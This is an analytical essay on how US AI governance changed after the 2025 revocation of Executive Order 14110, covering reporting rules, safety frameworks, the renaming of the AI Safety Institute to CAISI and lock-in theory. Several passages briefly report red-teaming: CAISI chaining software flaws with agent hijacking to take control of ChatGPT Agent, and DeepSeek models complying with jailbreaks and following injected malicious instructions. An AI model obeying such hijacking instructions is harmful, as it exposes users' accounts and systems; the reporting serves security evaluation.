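# The 2025 US federal retreat from Executive Order 14110 as a test of template lock-in

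## The Biden order, the template and lock-in

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main instrument for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence in the United States. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed more than 50 federal agencies to take over 100 actions, on subjects including workers' rights and government hiring. Only a few of its pages dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the fear that they might help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems.

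Those few pages were part of a wider approach that governments and AI companies developed between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. It had five elements: a published safety framework, an assessment of catastrophic risks before release, a size or capability threshold for who is covered, reporting to government, and a government body that tests models. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts and what safeguards it then applies. Together, the five elements formed a template that later laws and company policies could copy.

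Trump's revocation withdrew federal backing from part of the template, which makes it something like a natural experiment. US states, the European Union and developers could now keep the template or drop it. Those who kept it may have done so because leaving was difficult, which economists call lock-in, or because they thought it good policy. But the experiment works only for elements that the order had supported, and the order did not require the template's first element, the published safety framework.

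### What the order required of developers

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports, "on an ongoing basis", from companies developing or intending to develop "potential dual-use foundation models". A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and the physical and digital security around them. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find a model's flaws, and any steps it had taken to meet safety objectives. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations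 and computing power.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depended on capability. The wording appears in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

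Nobody can check whether a model meets that definition before the model exists. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order used compute thresholds to determine who had to report. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

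When Biden signed the order, its main computing threshold for reporting was higher than the computing power used to train any model then in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. An analysis from May 2025, after the order had been revoked, found only one model above the threshold, xAI's Grok-3. While the order was in force, the reporting requirement applied mostly to models that companies were planning to train.

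The red-team clause required companies to report test results, but nothing in section 4.2 required them to run the tests. A company had to give the government the results of tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had not yet issued. Until that guidance existed, the company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise notes that, even while the order was in effect, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report that a particular capability had emerged. Section 4.2 also gave no official the power to hold back a release.

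It also did not require developers to publish a safety framework. The information it called for went to the Commerce Department in confidence, and a company could have complied in full without ever stating in advance what level of risk would make it stop. This is central to the test, because a developer that kept publishing a safety framework after January 2025 was not continuing a practice that the order had once required.

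### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a one-off mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce needed a regulation to make the reports regular, so the Bureau published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, a company that planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would have had to notify the Bureau by email at a quarterly deadline. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any follow-up. Once its plans ended, the company would have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

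The Bureau left models trained on biological sequences to a separate survey. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, and estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) argued that this dull procedural measure was important because it would be enforceable, with civil and criminal penalties, and because the Bureau could ask about more than the topics on its list. Some Republican politicians and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and a poor basis for monitoring private companies in peacetime. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. Any lawsuit would probably have to come from the AI developers, who showed little interest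 in suing. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither opposed mandatory reporting as such, and Bullock concluded that it was "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course.

The comment period on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the proposal was based. FR Tracker (2024), a website that pairs proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version, and the Congressional Research Service reported in June 2025 that the reporting requirements were no longer in force.

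On reporting, Washington gave up one completed survey and an unfinished regulation. These created little lock-in, since no company had yet had to build its routines around a quarterly deadline. The revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged. The Bureau's proposal had cited that statute and an older order delegating the Act's powers, as well as Executive Order 14110. Trump had withdrawn an instruction to collect the reports without giving up the legal power to collect them.

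### Where the safety framework came from

Safety frameworks grew out of promises by companies, some of them made at the White House's request. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. Under the terms the White House published then, the companies would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They would also share information about managing risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

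That last promise comes close to a safety framework, but it is only to report what a finished system can do, whereas a safety framework commits the developer beforehand to act if a model reaches a stated level of danger.

The commitments came before the order. The September 2023 announcement called them a "bridge to government action", and when Apple signed in July 2024, the White House said the order had built on them. The commitments had never depended on the order, so its repeal removed only what the government had added to them.

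Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and set safeguards for each level. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, though no federal rule required either document. OpenAI's framework scored models from low to critical in four categories of risk, and ruled out deploying any model that still scored above medium once safeguards were in place.

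Publishing a safety framework became a common commitment at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments included no penalty, but they set a deadline of the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. American signatories therefore had to deliver their frameworks three weeks after the revocation, under an administration that had not asked for them.

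### The testing body

The order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating models. Its provisions on safety testing didn't mention a new institute, but within days of the signing the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. By July 2024 the institute had published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

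The institute's most concrete achievement came on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. This was pre-release testing in the strict sense, meaning that a government body tests a model before the developer releases it. But it depended on the companies' consent and on a Commerce Department decision that any later Secretary could reverse or leave standing. Revoking the order did not determine what happened to the institute.

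### What a revocation could reach

The five elements therefore had different roots, and the order held up some of them far more than others.

| Element of the template | Where it came from | What the order added | What revoking the order could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, 2023; Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks before release | White House voluntary commitments, July 2023; company policies | A duty to report red-team results; instructions to NIST to write guidance | The duty to report results, but not the testing |
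| Size or capability test for who is covered | The order, for the United States; the EU AI Act has its own line | The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23, and a definition by capability | The federal threshold, but not similar lines in other laws |
| Reporting to government | The order, under the Defense Production Act; a looser promise to share information in the 2023 commitments | The mandatory duty | The mandatory duty, but not voluntary sharing |
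| Government body that tests models | A Commerce Department decision that followed the order; agreements with two developers, August 2024 | Testing guidelines and a political mandate | The mandate, but not the institute or its agreements |

Mandatory reporting is the only element that depended entirely on the order. The compute threshold is a mixed case, because the idea had spread by January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 repeated the federal figure in almost the same words as the order, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) quotes both.

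The order's repeal could also matter beyond its legal reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that NIST's voluntary risk management framework outlived the order because it is "a standard, not a rule", and that the real loss was the order "as a coordinating instrument". That seems right. A voluntary document gives a new president nothing to repeal, but a company that made its promises at one administration's request may see less reason to keep them under the next, even if no law has changed. The survival of safety frameworks after January 2025 is therefore still evidence about the influence of reputation, habit, conviction and other governments, but it provides hardly any evidence about the durability of a federal mandate.

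### Lock-in and mere persistence

The idea of lock-in comes from the economics of technology. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why people still typed on a layout from the 1870s when the problem that had shaped it, clashing type bars, had long since disappeared. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. An office that switched alone would have had to retrain everyone it hired, so a rival layout, such as the one August Dvorak patented in 1936, could be faster and still lose. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed that Dvorak's layout was faster at all. If they are right, the most famous example of lock-in may not be lock-in.

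Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some lean toward A and the others toward B, but each adopter makes a technology more valuable to everyone who comes after, which is what "increasing returns" means. If a person who leans toward A values it at *a* and B at *b*, and every earlier adopter adds *r*, that person will choose B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. With *a* = 10, *b* = 8 and *r* = 0.5, a lead of more than four is enough. From that point everyone chooses B and its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to take over eventually, that small early accidents can decide which, and that the winner need not be the better one.

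In AI policy, the adopters are governments and developers. The increasing returns might come from, for example, a threshold that several laws share or one document that satisfies several regulators. Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement persists because of the switching cost, even among actors who would now choose another. The switching cost is what an actor loses by departing, whether in penalties, coordination, information or reputation. Departure means dropping an element of the template or replacing it with something that works differently; renaming it does not count.

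Persistence is only part of that definition. Suppose a developer keeps testing whether its models can help with biological weapons because its staff believe the danger is real. It is not locked in, since it would make the same choice starting from nothing. Lock-in requires an actor that would prefer to change course but is held back by the difficulty of doing so. In January 2025 the federal government plainly wanted to change course, and it was able to end mandatory reporting with one signature.

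## What Washington revoked, renamed and kept in 2025

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended mandatory reporting but left most of the template's other federal parts in place. His administration spent the next six months deciding what to do with them. It issued two executive orders in January 2025, renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new task list in June, and published a national AI plan in July.

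### The January orders

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025). That order revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to a later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is well down the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and another on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons for the whole list concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and he gave none specific to AI.

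In the same order, Trump told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Those memoranda included one from 2024 on AI, which had led to a federal taskforce on model testing.

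Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The opening paragraph describes the order as revoking existing AI policies, but the operative sections revoke nothing themselves and instead set up a procedure for finding measures to revoke.

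The president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser ran that procedure from the White House. They had to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action agencies had taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that conflicted with or obstructed the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had finished. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, which governed how federal agencies use and buy AI. The three advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

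In this review, officials checked whether a policy obstructed American dominance. Because the new policy included national security, an official who wanted to keep a testing program could defend it on the administration's own terms. The AI Safety Institute needed such a defense, since its origins gave the reviewers good grounds to put it on their list. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes the institute as founded at Biden's direction, and ANSI (2024), the private body that coordinates American technical standards, presented it as part of NIST's response to the revoked order.

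### The institute's uncertain spring

For a few weeks it looked as though the institute would be closed rather than renamed. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left on 5 February 2025. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

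Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were bracing for dismissal. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires with weak job protection, so an institute barely a year old could expect to lose many of its people. Axios described the institute as "gutted", and Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for" because the administration was reportedly about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff.

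The cuts that followed on 3 March were much smaller. According to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people. Axios (2025) added that 42 of them worked in the offices running the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. At most 31 therefore worked elsewhere at NIST. These figures exclude resignations, so they do not show the institute's total losses, but they do not fit the February reports that it had all but ceased to exist.

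### A new name and a new list of tasks

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

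This described the institute inaccurately, because its guidance and testing were voluntary. The reporting rule, which would have bound developers, came from a different part of the Commerce Department.

The list of tasks changed more substantially. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support institutions and coordination around it. Lutnick's statement lists six tasks and includes the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

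| Function | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping systems secure |
| Access to developers' models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks to test for | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
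| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines, including a draft on preventing misuse | Voluntary guidelines and standards, mainly on security |
| Work across government | Chairs a taskforce with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health | Coordinates with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | Not among its three goals | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
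| Foreign governments | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Washington kept the testing function nearly intact. CAISI would still reach voluntary agreements with developers and look for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The word "demonstrable" suggests less interest in speculative dangers, and Lutnick left out one that Biden's order had named, a model evading human control through deception. But "such as" leaves the list of risks open, so testers could have examined other risks without breaking the new instructions.

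The largest change was in foreign policy. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had tried to build a network of similar institutes abroad that would share methods and perhaps agree on what good testing looks like. CAISI's job under Lutnick was to represent American interests against foreign regulation and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. It still worked with its British counterpart, which had also changed its name, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute.

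Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School described the renaming as a substantive shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all" (Carvao, 2025). Lutnick would probably have agreed about the direction, since in his statement he presented the new body as "pro-innovation" and the old one as a cover for regulation.

Carvao is right about the purpose. But a government can change why it tests models without changing how it tests them, and the template covers only the testing. So a new justification or a new name is not a departure from the template unless the testing itself stopped or changed. Whether it did depends on CAISI's funding, access to models and work.

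### Money and access

CAISI's funding hardly changed. It received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the congressional agreement as providing "up to $10,000,000", which sets a maximum but no minimum. The think tank IFP put the working budget at about $15 million, because a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, made before the renaming, added roughly $5 million a year for two years.

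CAISI's list of tasks had meanwhile grown. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the work would cost $26 million a year and the full version $84 million. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, and its estimate depends on assumptions about salaries and staff numbers, but the administration broadly agreed that the budget should grow and asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and explained that the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector.

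The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued too. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) that it had worked with the body for more than a year to evaluate its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also described a newer project on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI received early access, which helped its staff understand how the system fitted together, and later tested the released version by attacking it.

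CAISI's team found two conventional software vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

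This is good evidence that the cooperation was real and technically serious. It is weaker evidence of pre-release testing, because CAISI carried out the attack on a product already on the market. The ongoing evaluations of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI mentioned are closer to the template, but the company gave less detail about them.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the same month, attributes this work to a task Trump set in July. It also mentions that CAISI had been helping American developers in this way for the past year, so the new administration had given a new mandate to a program that dated back to the Biden administration.

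CAISI had also rewritten the agreements by May 2026, when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who called the two partnerships "ongoing" under "updated" memoranda. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Both companies accepted the new terms, which still included access to models before release.

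In the spring of 2025 the administration could have closed the institute without much trouble. The institute had a small budget, no director, no statute of its own and two agreements that depended on goodwill. The administration was dismissing federal employees by the thousand and had a standing order to remove whatever obstructed AI development, but it kept the institute. The difficulty of closing it is unlikely to be why. The plan the administration published in July gives a more direct explanation.

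### America's AI Action Plan

The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists its authors as Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio in his role as national security adviser. They had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies but does not legally bind them.

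The full text, which an online archive reproduces as the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains the administration's clearest objection to Biden's order. In it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They objected to what the order might lead to, which makes sense because it had placed little burden on developers.

However, the three men accepted much of the Biden administration's view of the risks from frontier models. They wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Their case for testing American models also fitted a policy of competition with China. Because the United States was ahead, they argued, the dangers in its models were "likely to be a preview" of what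 foreign adversaries would soon have.

They made four recommendations under this heading:

- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.
- CAISI and the national security agencies should assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence", including in critical infrastructure.
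- Federal agencies, CAISI among them, should give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions should build evaluations related to national security and keep them up to date.

America's AI Action Plan also proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, on interpretability (understanding how models produce their output), on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to attack. It called for CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. It also suggested that regulators "explore the use of evaluations" in applying existing law to AI, which would give test results some legal weight. The institute's tests never had that under Biden.

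The recommendations on incident response covered what the government should do when an AI system fails or is attacked, but would not require developers to report incidents. NIST and CAISI would work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and portable equipment of emergency response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise its playbooks to require federal security chiefs to consult their agencies' chief AI officers and CAISI. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office would encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities responsibly.

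Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio proposed no other reporting duty. They set no compute threshold and didn't ask developers to publish safety frameworks. They told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary risk management framework, but didn't tell it to withdraw the document.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's sections on evaluation, interpretability and incident response, and thought that giving the government the people and authority to guard against the risks they address should be a bipartisan priority. The House Science Committee had already given some sign of bipartisan support in 2024, when it approved a bill to authorize a center much like CAISI. Its staff later noted that the plan's recommendations on evaluation were in line with that bill. Support in Congress for government testing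 therefore predated Lutnick's renaming of the institute and did not depend on Biden's order.

The passage on state laws was more contentious. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The plan recommended that Washington withhold AI-related funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". OMB would work with agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

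Caitlin Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, described this as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Bullock read it as a retreat from the moratorium. Bullock thought the funding threat was weak because it was hard to identify any significant AI-related federal funding that states received. Bullock also doubted that a telecommunications law could support broad preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The plan's text better supports Bullock's reading, since it preempted nothing and expressly allowed for some state laws. But Andrews's reading was the better guide to the administration's intentions, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed directly at state AI laws.

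### What CAISI did next

CAISI's most visible work after July 2025 was on Chinese models. On 30 September it published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

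The differences in security were much larger. When testers phrased requests using a common jailbreaking technique to get past the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

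Lutnick used the results as advertising, declaring that "American AI dominates" and that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to read the evaluation with some care, but CAISI's later reports were not always favorable to American companies. In the first evaluation, one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

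The May 2026 report also measured how far China was behind, with a method that examiners use to compare students who answered questions of unequal difficulty. The method uses the results to estimate each model's ability *θ* and each task's difficulty *δ*, assuming that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was near that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

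NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published between these two reports, assessed a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It described the model as the most capable from China at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but 7% in English.

All three evaluations covered models that anyone could already download, so they were not pre-release testing. They used many of the same skills, but their purpose was to inform buyers and policymakers about a rival's products. CAISI added this work to the template and carried it out alongside the voluntary testing of American models.

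CAISI also kept the taskforce that its predecessor had set up in November 2024 under Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce began with members from the Departments of Defense and Energy, ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. In a May 2026 note on its original announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, NIST wrote that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than 10 agencies. The taskforce had survived Trump's review of Biden's national security memoranda and grown afterwards, though the exact growth is hard to calculate because the 2024 list mixes whole departments with their component agencies.

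CAISI was also moving into standards. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on the security and compatibility of AI agents, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). But its position was still insecure. In June, the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research, after reports that officials had told it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

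### The federal record, item by item

The table gives each item's status in early 2026, before that year's executive orders. "Narrowed" means the item continued with a smaller scope or fewer requirements.

| Federal item | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Ended | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Mandatory reports on frontier models and computing clusters | Ended | Commerce never issued the final rule |
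| Federal compute thresholds for reporting | Ended | The Action Plan proposed no replacement |
| OMB rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Narrowed | Trump ordered a revision; by July 2025 the White House credited OMB with having reduced the rules |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed | It became CAISI, still inside NIST and with the same $10 million appropriation |
| The institute's mission | Narrowed | National security and competitiveness replaced AI safety as the stated aim; Lutnick added work on foreign models |
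| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Kept | CAISI later renegotiated the terms |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Kept | It grew to more than 10 agencies |
| Cooperation with institutes abroad | Narrowed | Joint work with the British institute continued; building an international network was no longer a listed task |
| NIST's voluntary risk management framework | Kept | The Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |

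## Four explanations and what each predicts

The record shows which parts of the template survived in the federal government, but not why. Dropping them may have been too difficult. Officials may have kept them because they thought them useful. The surviving parts may have been so minor that they hardly count. Or governments may have abandoned the template and then returned to it when AI models became more dangerous.

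### Why survival alone proves nothing

Lock-in is a special case of path dependence. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) starts with a general definition, under which a process is path dependent if an action affects the choices available later. Almost anything with a history meets that definition, so the paper sorts cases into degrees, according to whether a better action existed and whether anyone knew about it. Liebowitz and Margolis complained that economists used "path dependence" for three different claims, and that evidence for the weaker ones made the strongest seem more plausible than it was.

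| Degree | What it means | An example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | The early choice persists and would be costly to reverse, but no alternative would have been better | A developer still publishes a safety framework and is content with it |
| Second | The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody knew that at the time, and changing now may cost more than it gains | The developer would now prefer another method, but switching would cost more than it is worth |
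| Third | People knew, or know now, of a better alternative that was worth the cost of reaching, and did not take it | A better method is available and worth the cost, but each developer waits for the others to move |

The three cases look alike from outside because the developer publishes the same document in each. Lock-in in the ordinary sense begins with the second degree. The third degree is the strong form, which requires a better alternative that people knew about and could have adopted but didn't.

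Liebowitz and Margolis thought the strong form was rare, and their main example was the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines arrived in 1977. VHS used a larger cassette, so it could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Many people believed that Betamax was the better format and that VHS won by luck, but Betamax lost its early lead once buyers could get something they preferred.

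On this account, markets often escape lock-in because someone stands to profit from the better option and can pay others to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis reworked an example of Arthur's in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B gains more value as more people adopt it. If 100 people will eventually adopt, A's owner can afford to spend up to 1,450 to attract them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can subsidize the early adopters and win.

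This remedy is weaker in politics because nobody owns the wording of a safety law. But Congress could do something similar, since a single federal statute could move every state and developer to a new arrangement at once. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite a suggestion by the economist Oliver Williamson that politicians may deliberately make an arrangement hard to change, to bind the parties to a bargain. A law that is hard to repeal may therefore be working as legislators intended.

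They put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an avoidable error has persisted. The critic has to name a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of making the change.

### Lock-in

According to the lock-in explanation, Biden's officials left text that others could copy, and companies built routines around the same ideas. A shared vocabulary made each new rule cheaper to follow if it resembled the last. Anyone who abandoned the template would have lost those savings, so even actors who wanted something different kept it.

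The text was certainly available. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicted that parts of the Biden framework might persist "in letter or in spirit" in new regulations, including parts that newer methods of building models had made less useful. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine laws, bills and sets of commitments. They found that the order's compute threshold was still the reference point for most state bills.

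Economic theory supports the premise about routines. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organization's communication codes and channels to long-lasting capital assets. By 2025 a large AI developer had testing teams, danger thresholds and internal documents that all used the same terms. Replacing them would have meant writing off some of the investment in them, as when a factory scraps working machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related point by treating developers' safety frameworks as "foundational imprints", early choices that leave lasting traces in later models.

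Shared vocabulary matters most for states writing their first AI law, since they have no existing law to abandon. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railway lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the tracks they would connect to, even when their engineers favored another. A legislature writing its first frontier AI law in 2025 was in a similar position, because developers would have to follow its rules alongside those of other jurisdictions.

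*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended aligning standards across jurisdictions to reduce the burden on developers. Developers may reinforce this alignment. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) suggests that many will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law.

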